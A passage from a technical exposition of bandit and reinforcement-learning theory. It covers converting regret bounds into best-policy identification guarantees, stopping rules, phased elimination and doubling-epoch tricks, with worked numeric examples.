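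It would be better to combine the played policies into one policy with the same average value. In a contextual bandit, averaging the policies' action probabilities does this, because the contexts don't depend on the learner's actions. In an MDP, the averaged policy can have a much lower value. Suppose a learner goes left or right, then must pick the correct one of two buttons to earn 1. Policy A goes left and picks correctly only on the left, while policy B goes right and picks correctly only on the right. Both earn 1, but a policy that averages their action probabilities picks the wrong button half the time, so it earns only 0.5 on average.

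*Fast active learning for pure exploration in reinforcement learning* (Ménard, Darwiche Domingues and colleagues, 2020) describes the correct average, which weights the policies in each state by how likely they are to reach that state. In the example, only policy A goes left, so the average policy copies A's choice there and earns 1. Its gap is always R(K)/K, which would give a nearly optimal sample complexity. However, the learner can't compute this policy, because the weights depend on the true transition probabilities, which it doesn't know.

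### Running several copies and testing them

One practical repair is to run the learner several times and test what it recommends. Kaufmann, Ménard and colleagues (2020), in *Adaptive Reward-Free Exploration*, give this version:

1. Run M independent copies of the learner, each long enough that a random draw from its policies has a gap of at most ε₀ with probability at least 1/2.
2. Play each of the M recommended policies for N test rounds and record its average reward.
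3. Recommend the policy with the highest average.

Each copy only has to succeed half the time, so it needs 4C/ε₀² rounds, a number that doesn't depend on δ. The chance that all M copies fail is at most 2^−M, or 1 in 64 for six copies. If every test average is within ε′ of its policy's true value, picking the highest average loses at most 2ε′, so the final gap is at most ε₀ + 2ε′. By Hoeffding's inequality, the tests are this accurate with high enough probability when N is of order H²·log(M/δ)/ε′².

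The table applies this to an MDP with 10 steps, 20 states and 4 actions, for ε = 0.5. It uses C = H³SA = 80,000, ε₀ = 0.4 and ε′ = 0.05, and leaves out the constants and extra logarithms in the regret bound. The last row gives the rate from Domingues and colleagues' minimax lower bound, also without its constant.

| Method | Episodes for δ = 0.05 | Episodes for δ = 0.000001 |
|---|---|---|
| One random draw | 128 million | 320 million billion |
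| Copies and tests | 13 million | 50 million |
| Lower-bound rate | 1 million | 4.4 million |

At δ = 0.05, the saving comes from the learning phase, where six copies take 12 million episodes in total. The tests take fewer than a million more. At δ = 0.000001, the method needs 21 copies.

In general, the number of copies grows like log(1/δ), and so does the number of test rounds for each copy. The total number of test rounds therefore grows like log²(1/δ), but it is usually small because it isn't multiplied by the number of states or actions. *Optimistic Q-learning for average reward and episodic reinforcement learning* (2024) uses the same fix with 3·log(1/δ) copies, or nine at δ = 0.05.

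The copies share no data, which is wasteful. A worst-case regret bound sets the length of each run, so the method takes just as long on easy problems as on hard ones.

### Stopping when the bounds meet

The other repair keeps a single learner and lets the data determine when it stops. UCB-VI already computes an upper bound on the value of each action. Subtracting the bonus instead of adding it gives a lower bound. BPI-UCRL, also from Kaufmann and colleagues, uses both kinds of bound in an algorithm of this type:

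- **Sampling:** play the policy with the highest upper bound.
- **Stopping:** stop when the highest upper bound and the highest lower bound on the value of the starting state differ by at most ε.
- **Recommendation:** recommend the policy with the highest lower bound.

If all the bounds are valid, the recommended policy's value is at least its lower bound. That lower bound is at most ε below the highest upper bound, which is at least V*. The policy's value is therefore at most ε below V*, and this guarantee is available when the learner stops.

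The two rooms from the UCB-VI example show why the played and recommended policies can differ. Their upper bounds were 0.6 and 0.8, and subtracting the bonuses from the estimates instead of adding them gives lower bounds of 0.4 and 0. The learner visits the second room next because its upper bound is higher, but it would recommend the first if it had to stop now because its lower bound is higher. The second room's value could exceed the first's by as much as 0.4, so the learner can stop only if ε is at least 0.4.

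The proof that BPI-UCRL stops reuses the regret proof for UCB-VI. In each episode, the difference between the two bounds is at most about the sum of the bonuses along the path. Over T episodes, these sums add up to at most about √(BT), where B is of order H⁴SA·(log(1/δ) + S). If the learner still hasn't stopped, the difference was above ε every time, so

εT ≤ √(BT), which gives T ≤ B/ε².

The confidence parameter now appears only inside a logarithm, because the learner checks a particular policy instead of drawing one at random.

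The sample complexity is therefore of order H⁴SA·(log(1/δ) + S)/ε², up to further logarithms. Kaufmann quotes it without the added S, but that term matters unless δ is extremely small, since log(1/δ) is only 3 at δ = 0.05, even with 20 states. With the S included, the rate for the MDP in the table is about 74 million episodes, compared with 13 million for copies and tests. However, BPI-UCRL may stop after far fewer episodes than its bound, while the copies always run for their full length.

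Kaufmann and colleagues tested BPI-UCRL on a row of 31 states, with the start in the middle and a reward at the right end. The algorithm concentrated on the half with the reward. It stopped much sooner than a related algorithm that explores without using the rewards, even though the two have nearly the same worst-case guarantee.

Ménard and colleagues improved the rate with an algorithm called BPI-UCBVI. It uses bonuses based on the observed variance, and computes an upper bound on the gap of the policy it is about to play. When that bound falls to ε, it stops and recommends this policy. Recommending the current policy is safe here because the learner has checked it first. The sample complexity is of order

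H³SA·log(1/δ)/ε²,

up to other logarithms, which matches the minimax lower bound.

The theorem requires ε to be at most 1/S², or 0.0025 with 20 states. At that accuracy, the rate alone gives 38 billion episodes in the example, and the theorem's explicit constant is above 10¹⁵. The result establishes how the number of episodes grows with each parameter, but it can't be used to predict how long a run will take.

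### Stopping sooner on easier problems

Tirinzoni, Al-Marjani and Kaufmann (2022), in *Optimistic PAC Reinforcement Learning*, proved an instance-dependent bound for BPI-UCRL. Ignoring smaller terms, the number of episodes is at most of order

sum over steps, states and actions of H⁴·log(1/δ)/(p·max{g, ε}²).

Here g is a type of gap. Each policy that can reach the state and action in question has a largest loss in value among the states it might visit, and g is the smallest of these largest losses. The other new quantity, p, is the smallest positive probability with which any deterministic policy reaches that state and action.

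In the earlier example, the good first action led to s₂ in only 1% of episodes, so p is 0.01 and the bound includes a factor of 100. Tirinzoni and colleagues conjecture that optimistic learners can't avoid this dependence on p in the worst case. MOCA's bound uses the largest probability of reaching each state instead of p, but its gaps can be smaller, so neither bound is always better. When transitions are deterministic, p is 1 for everything the learner can reach, and optimistic learners come within a factor of about H³ of the instance-dependent lower bound.

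### The same learner with and without a stopping rule

If a learner bounds the gap of each policy it plays, the sum of these bounds also bounds its regret, and stopping when one of them falls to ε gives a PAC guarantee. *Tight Sample Complexity Bounds for Entropic Best Policy Identification* (Essakine and Vernade, 2026) uses this approach for a learner whose objective accounts for risk as well as average reward.

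They measure the value of a policy by the entropic risk measure,

(1/β)·ln E[exp(βX)],

where X is the total reward in an episode. A positive β gives more weight to high rewards, and a negative β to low ones. If X is 0 or 10 with equal probability, its mean is 5, but its entropic value is 9.3 for β = 1 and 0.7 for β = −1.

Rare outcomes can have a large effect on this value, so learning is much harder. Let G be the largest total reward possible in one episode. When |β|G is large and ε is small, Essakine and Vernade's algorithm, Entropic-BPI, needs order

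e^(|β|G)·SAH·log(1/δ)/(β²ε²)

episodes, up to further logarithms, and they prove a lower bound of the same form. Converting the best earlier regret bounds by a random draw would give e^(2|β|H) and a factor of 1/δ². With |β| = 1 and G = H = 10, the exponential factor falls from about 485 million to 22,000.

Without the stopping rule, the same optimistic learner has regret of order

(1/|β|)·√(e^(|β|G)·SAHK)

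over K episodes, plus a term that grows only logarithmically with K. The leading term matches a lower bound, up to logarithms. But the other term contains e^(|β|H)·S²AH, which can be enormous. With 20 states, 4 actions and the values above, it remains larger until about 7 billion episodes, ignoring logarithms.

Essakine and Vernade point out that the regret result doesn't follow directly from the PAC result, because only the final policy matters for identification. Both proofs work because the algorithm bounds the gap of every policy it plays.

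### Converting rates and transferring lower bounds

The random draw also works when regret grows at a rate other than √T. If regret is at most f·T^α for some α below 1, the average gap is at most f·T^(α−1). For a fixed chance of failure, this falls to order ε after about

(f/ε)^(1/(1−α))

rounds. *Settling the Sample Complexity of Online Reinforcement Learning* (2023) states this general rule. Regret of order T^(1/2) gives a sample complexity of order 1/ε², and regret of order T^(2/3) gives 1/ε³.

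The rule also gives lower bounds on regret. If every learner needs at least order ε^(−q) rounds to find a good policy, then no learner can have regret that grows more slowly than about T^(1−1/q). Otherwise, drawing at random from that learner's policies would produce a good policy in fewer rounds. The 1/δ² factor doesn't affect this argument, which needs only a constant probability of success.

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2025) prove matching pairs of this kind in *The Query Complexity of Uniform Pricing*. In their setting, a seller posts one price to a group of buyers and learns only whether anyone accepts it. The seller wants to find, with probability at least 2/3, a price whose expected revenue is within ε of the best.

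With a single buyer, the problem is easier if the distribution of the buyer's value is "regular", meaning that revenue is a concave function of the probability of a sale. The seller can then narrow down the best price with a method similar to binary search. A monotone hazard rate, which is a stricter condition, also allows this. But with several buyers, a sale depends on the highest value among them, and revenue may no longer be concave. The table gives the rates up to logarithmic factors.

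| Buyers | Trials to find a good price | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| One, regular | ε^−2 | T^(1/2) |
| Two, monotone hazard rate | at least ε^(−5/2) | at least T^(3/5) |
| Two, regular | ε^−3 | T^(2/3) |
| Three, monotone hazard rate | ε^−3 | T^(2/3) |

The ε^−3 bound comes from a revenue curve that is almost flat, with one bump of height about ε. The bump could be in any of about 1/ε separate price ranges, and checking each range takes order 1/ε² trials. For ε = 0.01, checking 100 ranges with 10,000 trials each takes about a million trials. A seller with regret of order T^(3/5) could find a good price in only about 100,000 trials by drawing one of its past prices at random, so regret that low must be impossible here. Chen and colleagues use their own reduction to extend their lower bounds to regret. Every pair in the table fits the general rule.

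A lower bound on regret doesn't imply a lower bound on the number of rounds needed for identification, because regret includes the loss from exploring, which doesn't count against an identification algorithm. In the earlier survey example, converting the T^(2/3) lower bound on regret would wrongly imply that identification takes order 1/ε³ rounds.

### Why an instance-dependent regret bound can't simply be converted

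The conversion requires a rule for when to stop. A minimax bound contains only known quantities such as H, S and A, so K can be calculated in advance. An instance-dependent bound contains unknown gaps, so there may be no way to tell when regret is low enough for the random draw to work.

Tirinzoni and colleagues proved that this can make a very large difference. They define T_ε as the first time the average expected regret is at most εδ, which is when the random draw would meet the PAC guarantee. Their example is an MDP whose states form a binary tree. The learner's path through the tree doesn't affect its expected regret, because all the rewards there have mean zero and every path leads to the same final state, where one action earns ε on average and the other earns nothing.

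For a regret minimiser, this is only a two-armed bandit. The choices in the tree don't matter, so it just has to learn the better final action. Tirinzoni and colleagues show that a version of UCB-VI reaches the target by

T_ε ≤ (2/(ε²δ))·(36·ln(2SAH) + 16·ln(17/(ε²δ)) + 9ε²) + 1.

The number of states and actions appears only inside a logarithm.

An identification algorithm has a much harder task because its guarantee must hold for every MDP. Another MDP might look the same but have an average reward slightly above ε for one action near the bottom of the tree. To rule this out, the learner has to try each of these actions on the order of log(1/δ)/ε² times. There are at least SA/4 of them, so any (ε, δ)-PAC algorithm needs an average of at least

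SA·ln(1/(4δ))/(16ε²)

episodes on the original MDP.

With a million states, 10 actions, 21 steps, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, T_ε is at most about 3.5 million episodes, while identification takes at least 100 million. The difference appears only in large problems. With 20 states and 4 actions, the lower bound for identification is about 800 episodes, far below the upper bound on T_ε.

In the original MDP, every policy is within ε of the best, so a random guess would be acceptable. The learner needs the extra episodes to establish that the tree contains no better policy. For this reason, an instance-dependent regret bound can't replace a separate analysis of the stopping time. The example also settles a question that Wagenmaker and colleagues left open about MOCA. Its bound includes a term that contributes order 1/ε² for each nearly optimal action, and the example shows that this term is unavoidable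 in the worst case.

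## Using doubling epochs to give a PAC learner low regret

An identification algorithm can also serve as the first stage of a learner that has to earn rewards. In the simplest design, explore-then-commit, the learner runs the algorithm and then plays the recommended policy in every remaining round. A company does this when it tests two web pages and then shows everyone the winner. The loss depends on the accuracy ε of the test, and for any fixed ε the total loss can become large if the run is long enough.

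### Committing at a fixed accuracy

An identification guarantee ensures only that the recommended policy has a gap of at most ε, so the learner may keep losing up to ε per round after it commits. With ε = 0.2, for example, the site with two headlines may settle on the worse one and lose 0.1 clicks per visitor for as long as it runs.

Dann and colleagues point out that many algorithms with a mistake-count PAC guarantee behave like this, because they stop learning once they find a policy within ε of the best. They prove that for any fixed ε and δ, a learner can satisfy its PAC bound and still have regret proportional to T.

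A smaller ε reduces the loss after committing but makes the test longer. Suppose identification takes C/ε² rounds, where C depends on the size of the problem and on log(1/δ), and each of these rounds loses at most 1. Regret is then at most

C/ε² + εT.

The bound is smallest when ε = (2C/T)^(1/3), where it is about 1.9·C^(1/3)·T^(2/3). For equal sampling of two headlines with δ = 0.000001, C is about 29. With a million visitors, the best ε is then 0.039 and the bound is about 58,000 clicks, while √(CT) is about 5,400.

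A PAC bound alone can't give a better rate than T^(2/3). To prove this, Dann and colleagues consider a learner that plays a policy with the largest possible gap, H, for the first C/ε² episodes and a policy with gap ε from then on. It satisfies a mistake bound of C/ε², and its regret is

εT + C(H − ε)/ε².

In short runs, most of this total comes from the early episodes, and in long runs, most comes from the εT term. Relative to T^(2/3), the total is smallest when T is of order CH/ε³, where it is still of order T^(2/3). With C = 29, H = 1 and ε = 0.1, this happens at about 52,000 rounds. A learner that runs much longer needs a smaller ε to keep the total at that order.

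### Committing once the data are clear

A test of two headlines can have much lower regret than this bound, because each showing of the worse headline loses, on average, only the gap Δ between their click rates and not a whole click. Suppose the site alternates the headlines until it can tell them apart with an error probability of about 1/T. The test takes on the order of ln T/Δ² visitors, so regret is of order ln T/Δ, the same rate as UCB1's.

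The constant is still worse than it needs to be. Garivier, Kaufmann and Lattimore (2016), in *On Explore-Then-Commit Strategies*, proved that explore-then-commit is necessarily suboptimal for two arms with normally distributed rewards, whether or not the learner knows the gap Δ. *Instance-dependent sequential limits as an exact information ledger* (2026) states the constants for rewards with variance 1. As T grows, the regret of explore-then-commit is at least about 4 ln T/Δ if the learner doesn't know the gap, and ln T/Δ if it does. The Lai–Robbins argument gives lower bounds half as large in both cases for learners that never have to commit.

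When the gap is unknown, the difference in regret comes from uncertainty about the better arm. After equal sampling, both averages are equally unreliable, so the true means could be equal if each average were off by only half the gap. A low-regret learner pulls the better arm so often that its estimate of that arm's mean is almost exact. Only the worse arm's mean is then in doubt, and its average would have to be off by almost the whole gap for the means to be equal. Clicks have a variance of about a quarter, so for the two headlines and a million visitors the constants give a regret of about 138 clicks for explore-then-commit and 69 for the best sequential learner.

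These results assume that the learner follows a fixed pattern, such as alternation, until it commits. Without that condition, UCB1 would count as an explore-then-commit algorithm that explores forever. *Double Explore-then-Commit* (2020) notes that existing algorithms for batched bandits, where the learner needs results only at the end of each stage, have the same weakness because they use the two-stage design. It proposes adding more stages to fix this.

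With more than two arms, this factor of two matters less than the pulls that equal sampling wastes on obviously bad arms.

### Halving the target error

Instead of fixing ε, a learner can work in epochs and halve the target each time. In epoch k, the target error is

εₖ = 2^(−k),

and the learner allows itself a failure probability of δ/(2k²). These probabilities add up to 0.82δ over infinitely many epochs, so with probability at least 1 − δ, no epoch ever fails. The extra confidence is cheap. In epoch 20, when the target error is about one in a million, it adds only 6.7 to ln(1/δ).

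Reaching the target εₖ takes about C/εₖ² = C·4ᵏ rounds of exploration, if we treat C as constant even though it grows slowly with k. Each exploration phase is therefore four times as long as the one before. When a learner reaches ε by repeated halving, all the phases before the last add only about a third to the exploration it would need if it aimed for ε from the start.

The regret depends on which policies the learner plays while it explores.

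### Exploring with any policy

If the learner may explore with any policy, each exploratory round can lose as much as 1. It then makes sense to follow each exploration phase with a period of playing the policy it has just found, which loses at most εₖ per round. The two phases lose equal amounts if the second one lasts C/εₖ³ rounds:

C/εₖ² + εₖ·(C/εₖ³) = 2C/εₖ² = 2C·4ᵏ.

An epoch now lasts at least C·8ᵏ rounds, so at the end of epoch k, 4ᵏ is at most (T/C)^(2/3). Adding up the epochs gives

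R(T) ≤ 2C(4 + 16 + … + 4ᵏ) ≤ (8/3)·C·4ᵏ ≤ (8/3)·C^(1/3)·T^(2/3).

If the run stops partway through an epoch, only the constant in the regret bound changes. With doubling epochs, the learner no longer needs to know T and its regret is no longer linear, but the regret grows at the same rate as with a single well-tuned test. Changing the length of the committed phase doesn't improve this rate, because a shorter phase means too much exploration and a longer one keeps the learner too long on a policy it could have improved.

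Langford and Zhang's *The Epoch-Greedy Algorithm for Contextual Multi-armed Bandits* gives an algorithm that achieves this rate for contextual bandits without knowing T. Its regret is at most of order S^(1/3)·T^(2/3), where S measures the complexity of the set of policies and takes the place of C. In some problems, such as the earlier example in which only a survey reveals what visitors would click on, no algorithm can improve on the T^(2/3).

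### Exploring only with survivors

Now suppose that earlier epochs have eliminated every policy with a gap above 4εₖ, and that the learner explores only with the survivors. Epoch k still takes C/εₖ² rounds, but each one loses at most 4εₖ, so the epoch adds at most

4εₖ·(C/εₖ²) = 4C/εₖ = 4C·2ᵏ

to the regret. The learner doesn't need a committed phase, because exploring is now about as cheap as committing. At the end of epoch k, T is at least C·4ᵏ, so 2ᵏ is at most √(T/C) and

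R(T) ≤ 4C(2 + 4 + … + 2ᵏ) ≤ 8C·2ᵏ ≤ 8√(CT).

Both learners halve their target error in the same way, but only the second achieves √T regret, because its loss per exploratory round falls along with the target. For C = 100 and a million rounds, C^(1/3)·T^(2/3) is about 46,000 and √(CT) is 10,000. For a billion rounds, they are about 4.6 million and 316,000.

The same calculation appears in recent work on more complicated bandits. *Experimental Design for Semiparametric Bandits* (2025) shows that the best arm survives every phase with high probability, and bounds 2^L by a constant times √(T/(d·log(dK/δ))), where L is the index of the last phase and d is the number of features that describe each arm. The factor d·log(dK/δ) takes the place of C. In *Batched Stochastic Linear Bandits with 1-Bit Communication Constraints* (2026), phased elimination contributes a term of order √(dT·log(K/δ)) to the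 regret.

*Breaking the $T^{3/4}$ Barrier for Regret Minimization With Bi-Dimensional CDFs* (2026) uses both kinds of exploration in one algorithm. In the first phase the learner may choose badly, so the proof counts a loss of 1 for every round. In the second phase the learner plays only options that passed the first, so the proof counts a loss of 8 times the accuracy parameter for every round, which is the largest gap still possible.

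### Phased elimination

For a plain bandit, the restricted scheme is a variant of successive elimination that checks the data only at the end of each epoch. *UCB Revisited* (Auer and Ortner, 2011) analysed the regret of an early version. The version below follows *Uniform Last-Iterate Guarantee for Bandits and Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) and takes the confidence parameter δ as input.

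```
active = all K arms
for k = 1, 2, 3, ...
    ε = 2^(-k)
    m = 2 · ln(4Kk²/δ) / ε², rounded up
    pull every active arm m times
    compute each arm's average from this epoch only
    leader = active arm with the highest average
    recommend the leader
    remove every arm whose average is more than ε below the leader's
```

By Hoeffding's inequality, the average of m pulls is off by ε/2 or more with probability at most 2·exp(−mε²/2), which is at most δ/(2Kk²). Over all arms and epochs, these probabilities add up to less than δ. So with probability at least 1 − δ, every average is within ε/2 of the true mean in every epoch, and three things follow:

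- The best arm's average is never more than ε below the leader's, so the best arm always survives.
- An arm with a gap above 2ε trails the best arm's average by more than ε, so it doesn't survive. The next epoch has half the target error, so its arms have gaps of at most four times their new target, as the derivation assumed.
- The leader has a gap of at most ε.

The table shows a run on the four headlines from earlier, with click rates of 0.6, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and δ = 0.000001. We assume that observed click rates equal the true ones.

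| Epoch | Target error | Showings per active headline | Visitors | Headlines left at the end | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 133 | 532 | 4 | 106 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 576 | 2,304 | 2 | 461 |
| 3 | 0.125 | 2,405 | 4,810 | 2 | 241 |
| 4 | 0.0625 | 9,913 | 19,826 | 1 | 991 |

The site loses 1,799 clicks over 27,472 visitors and none after that. The average loss per visitor falls from 0.2 to 0.05 when the site drops the two weakest headlines. If the site had kept all four headlines until the end of epoch 4, it would have lost about 10,400 clicks.

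This is still a lot of regret for an easy problem, since the Lai–Robbins formula gives only about 107 clicks for these headlines and a million visitors. Phased elimination loses more because it discards its old data at the start of each epoch, shows the last two headlines equally often, and requires extremely high confidence before it removes one. A larger δ lowers the required confidence. With δ = 0.05, the same run would lose 760 clicks over 11,890 visitors.

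### An answer after every epoch

At the end of each epoch, the learner makes a recommendation with a guaranteed bound on its error. In the example, the leader's gap is at most 0.25 after 2,836 visitors and at most 0.125 after 7,646. The user can stop at the end of any epoch and doesn't have to choose ε in advance, because all of these bounds hold simultaneously with probability at least 1 − δ.

When ε is a power of one half, reaching it takes at most about

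(8/3)·K·ln(4Kk²/δ)/ε²

pulls, where k = log₂(1/ε). Other values of ε can take up to four times as many, because the learner has to finish the epoch with the next smaller target. The minimax lower bound is of order K·log(1/δ)/ε², so phased elimination matches it apart from the logarithm of K and a term that grows like the logarithm of log(1/ε). With C = 2K·ln(4Kk²/δ), the earlier derivation gives regret of order √(KT), again up to logarithms. The same run therefore achieves both minimax rates.

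The learner's regret is also smaller on easier problems. It eliminates an arm with gap Δ by the end of the first epoch whose target is below Δ/2, so it pulls that arm at most on the order of ln(4Kk²/δ)/Δ² times, where k is the index of that epoch.

The regret bound holds only with probability 1 − δ. In the remaining runs, the learner may remove the best arm, and then its regret grows in proportion to T. Because δ stays fixed, more data never makes this failure less likely. A user who wants more certainty has to choose a smaller δ at the start, which increases the regret. Reducing δ from 0.05 to 0.000001 makes failure 50,000 times less likely and multiplies the regret in the example by 2.4.

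### When less confidence is enough

Auer and Ortner's algorithm doesn't use the same confidence at every level. It starts with a guess of 1 for the gap, written Δ̃, and halves the guess after each epoch. In each epoch it pulls every surviving arm until that arm has had

2·ln(TΔ̃²)/Δ̃²

pulls in total, including those from earlier epochs. It then removes arms whose averages are more than about Δ̃ below the leader's.

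Each of the learner's confidence bounds may fail with probability 1/(TΔ̃²), which increases as the guessed gap Δ̃ gets smaller. This is sensible for regret, because confusing two nearly equal arms adds little regret per round. If the learner wrongly settles on an arm with a gap of about Δ̃, its regret over the whole run is at most about TΔ̃. Multiplying this by the failure probability gives an expected regret of order 1/Δ̃, which is no more than the regret from testing at that level.

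As a result, an arm with gap Δ adds regret of order ln(TΔ²)/Δ instead of UCB1's ln(T)/Δ. For a million rounds, ln T is 13.8, while ln(TΔ²) is 9.2 for a gap of 0.1 and 4.6 for a gap of 0.01. In the worst case, Auer and Ortner's bound is of order

√(KT)·ln(K·ln K)/√(ln K).

The factor after √(KT) doesn't grow with T, and is about 2.9 for 100 arms.

Their algorithm improves the rate but not the constants. For a gap of 0.1 and a million rounds, their theorem gives a bound of about 3,900 clicks, compared with 1,105 from the simple bound for UCB1. If observed rates equal the true ones in a run on the original two headlines, their algorithm shows the worse headline 4,235 times and loses about 424 clicks, while UCB1 loses 249.

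The weaker confidence also makes the algorithm less useful for identification. With a million rounds, a single confidence bound may fail with probability 1 in 3,900 when the guessed gap is 0.0625, and 1 in 15 when it is 0.004. A PAC guarantee requires the same δ however small the gap is, as long as it is above ε. (The algorithm also needs to know T, and Auer and Ortner handle an unknown horizon by restarting it with larger guesses.)

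### What restricted exploration gives up

In a plain bandit, pulling an arm gives information only about that arm, so the learner has no reason to pull one it has already eliminated. In other problems, a bad policy can be the best source of information about good ones, but a learner restricted to policies it hasn't eliminated stops playing it.

In the two-step MDP from earlier, elimination soon removes every policy that takes the bad first action, even though that action is the fastest way to reach the rarely visited state s₂. Using only the remaining policies, the learner needs about 50 times as many episodes to find the best policy.

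The survey is another example. Suppose the site can see clicks, has 1,000 headlines, and wants an accuracy of 0.01. About 10,000 surveys would still be enough, ignoring constants and logarithms. But elimination drops the survey early, and the site then has to test the headlines separately, which can take about 10 million visitors. If the site can't see clicks, it learns nothing once the survey is dropped, so restricted exploration fails.

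Restricting exploration doesn't always worsen the minimax rate. In a linear bandit, each arm's mean reward is a linear function of d known features, so pulling one arm gives information about others. Liu and colleagues describe a version of phased elimination that pulls a small, informative selection of the surviving arms in each epoch. Whichever arms have survived, this takes on the order of d·log(K/δ)/ε² pulls, up to smaller logarithms. With 10 features and 10,000 arms, the factor d is 1,000 times smaller than the factor K it replaces. An eliminated arm might have been more informative on a particular problem, but the learner can achieve this rate without it.

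### Restricting the models instead of the policies

The regret version of E2D⁺, the algorithm by Foster and colleagues, instead keeps a shrinking set of plausible models of the environment and can still play any policy. Each of its epochs has a structure similar to the PAC version's, but it doesn't run that version as a subroutine.

The PAC version can tolerate rounds in which its estimate of the environment is badly wrong, because its final test picks out a good round, but a regret minimiser loses reward in the bad rounds. It also has to use a single distribution over policies, p, for both exploring and earning reward.

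Foster and colleagues solve this with epochs of doubling length. Each epoch has two phases:

1. **Exploration.** In each round, the learner estimates the model, choosing only from mixtures of models that the previous epoch left plausible. It solves the regret game with this estimate as the reference model, and plays a policy drawn from the resulting p.
2. **Refinement.** The learner picks a few exploration rounds at random, replays their distributions, and fits new models to the data. It looks for a round whose original estimate agrees with the new one. The models close to that new estimate form the plausible set for the next epoch.

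The refinement phase is modelled on the PAC version's final test, but its rounds also count towards regret. The learner therefore stops replaying a distribution as soon as the two estimates disagree too much.

The plausible set protects the learner in rounds where its estimate is wrong. The average gap of p in such a round is the sum of three differences:

- the true best value minus the best value under the estimate;
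- the best value under the estimate minus the value of p under the estimate;
- the value of p under the estimate minus its true value.

The previous epoch's refinement keeps the first difference small. The regret game limits the second, because in this version the opponent may also choose the estimated model. The third can be large in a single round, but the estimation method limits its total over the epoch. Apart from this estimation error, then, even a round with a bad estimate loses little more than the previous epoch's target.

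The regret adds up much as it does in phased elimination. Epoch i has on the order of 2ⁱ rounds, and the radius of the game shrinks in proportion to 2^(−i/2). If the regret coefficient is proportional to the radius, the epoch adds regret of order 2^(i/2), so most of the regret comes from the last few epochs and the total grows as √T. The theorem requires the coefficient to fall no faster than the square of the radius. If it falls exactly that fast, every epoch adds about the same regret, and the theorem's bound contains an extra factor of log T.

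E2D⁺ limits the average loss in each round, so it can keep using an informative bad policy with a small probability. Suppose that a site can run surveys and that one of its 1,000 headlines is better than the rest, which are equally good. Over a million visitors, elimination without surveys has a worst-case regret of order √(KT), or about 32,000 clicks. Occasional surveys reduce this to order T^(2/3), or 10,000 clicks. Both figures leave out constants and logarithms, and the guarantee for E2D⁺ includes a factor of log T, which is about 14 here, so the theorem doesn't establish an advantage at this size.

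## Doubling the horizon and doubling the data

Phased elimination and E2D⁺ use longer and longer epochs because they are designed to reach a smaller error in each one. Epochs can also double in length because the learner does not know how long it will run, loses reward each time it changes policy, or relies on a model that takes a long time to train.

### Restarting when the horizon is unknown

Some learning algorithms need the horizon T before they start, such as UCB-VI, whose bonus contains T. But a website's operator seldom knows how many visitors the site will have. The usual remedy, which Auer, Cesa-Bianchi, Freund and Schapire proposed in 1995, is to start with a guessed horizon of 1. Each time the horizon runs out, the algorithm discards everything it has learned and restarts with a horizon twice as long.

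Suppose that a learner tuned for n rounds has regret of at most c√n. Epoch i, counting from zero, lasts 2ⁱ rounds and adds at most c(√2)ⁱ. If the run stops during epoch k, the total regret is at most

c(1 + √2 + … + (√2)ᵏ) ≤ (√2/(√2 − 1))·c·√(2ᵏ).

The epochs before epoch k last 2ᵏ − 1 rounds in total, so T is at least 2ᵏ and

R(T) ≤ (√2/(√2 − 1))·c√T ≈ 3.41·c√T.

Not knowing the horizon therefore multiplies the regret bound by at most 3.41. Besson and Kaufmann (2018), in *What Doubling Tricks Can and Can't Do for Multi-Armed Bandits*, show that the best growth factor for √T bounds is about 2.62 instead of 2, but this only lowers the multiplier to 3.33. More recently, Wu, Zhong and Yang (2025), in *Learning to Lead*, use the doubling trick to handle an unknown number of rounds when a learner sets incentives for someone with hidden preferences.

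The same calculation works for a bound of order T^γ with any γ between 0 and 1. The factor is 2^γ/(2^γ − 1), which is 2.7 for T^(2/3) and 15 for T^0.1. The factor grows without limit as γ approaches zero, which suggests the trick will fail for logarithmic regret.

### Logarithmic regret needs faster growth

It does fail. If a learner tuned for n rounds has regret c·ln n, epoch i adds c·i·ln 2. The early epochs no longer become negligible next to the last one, and the total is

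c·ln 2·(1 + 2 + … + k) ≈ c·(ln T)²/(2 ln 2).

For the two headlines with click rates of 0.6 and 0.5, the lowest possible growth rate of regret gives c = 4.9, or about 68 lost clicks over a million visitors. With restarts, the same formula gives about 540 lost clicks, even if we count the ten shortest epochs as choosing headlines by coin toss. Besson and Kaufmann prove that, for any constant growth factor, if the original regret is at least of order log T, the regret with restarts is at least of order log² T.

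To keep a logarithmic bound, the learner needs far fewer epochs, which it can get by squaring the length each time. The epochs then last 2, 4, 16, 256, 65,536 and about 4.3 billion rounds, or 2^(2ᵏ) in general. The logarithm of the length doubles from one epoch to the next, so the regret bounds for all the epochs add up to at most twice the bound for the last one. The run has completed the second-to-last epoch, so ln T is at least half the logarithm of the last length. The total is therefore at most 4c·ln T. Auer and Ortner used this schedule for their own algorithm, which weakened their bound by a factor of about 8.

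But squaring the horizon weakens √T bounds. Shortly after a restart, the learner is tuned for about T² rounds, and a bound of √(T²) = T is trivial. Besson and Kaufmann suspect that a better bound is possible, but a proof would have to use more than the learner's original √T bound. For example, suppose a learner tuned for n rounds chooses at random in its first √n rounds and then follows an optimal algorithm. The random choices add at most √n to its regret, so it keeps the √n rate. After the epoch of 65,536 rounds, however, it restarts with a horizon of 4.3 billion and chooses at random for another 65,536 rounds. By then the site has had about 131,000 visitors and has lost about 3,300 clicks on the most recent half of them. This happens after every restart, so the regret at the end of each random phase is proportional to T.

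A compromise is to raise the length to a power smaller than 2 each time. With a power of 1.1, a √T bound becomes T^0.55, up to a constant, while a logarithmic bound grows by a factor of 12 instead of 4. Besson and Kaufmann wanted a single schedule that preserves both kinds of bound, because the algorithm kl-UCB++ has the best rate of each kind but needs to know T. They did not find one, and they conjecture that restarts will never preserve the exact Lai–Robbins constant.

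In their simulations with nine arms and 45,678 rounds, the guess of the horizon grew too slowly when it was doubled or raised to the power of 1.1 at each restart. Both schedules restarted often early on, which made the regret shoot up. The best schedule squared its guess, from 200 to 40,000. It performed as well as the version that knew T until round 40,000, when it restarted and its regret jumped.

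### Changing policy when a visit count doubles

In the episodic problems discussed so far, the learner returns to the start after every episode, so it loses nothing by changing policy. In an MDP without episodes, it has to continue from wherever it is. Suppose two workshops are 10 steps apart and each gives a reward of about 0.5 per step. If the learner's estimate of which is better keeps changing, and it turns around each time, it never arrives at either one and earns no reward.

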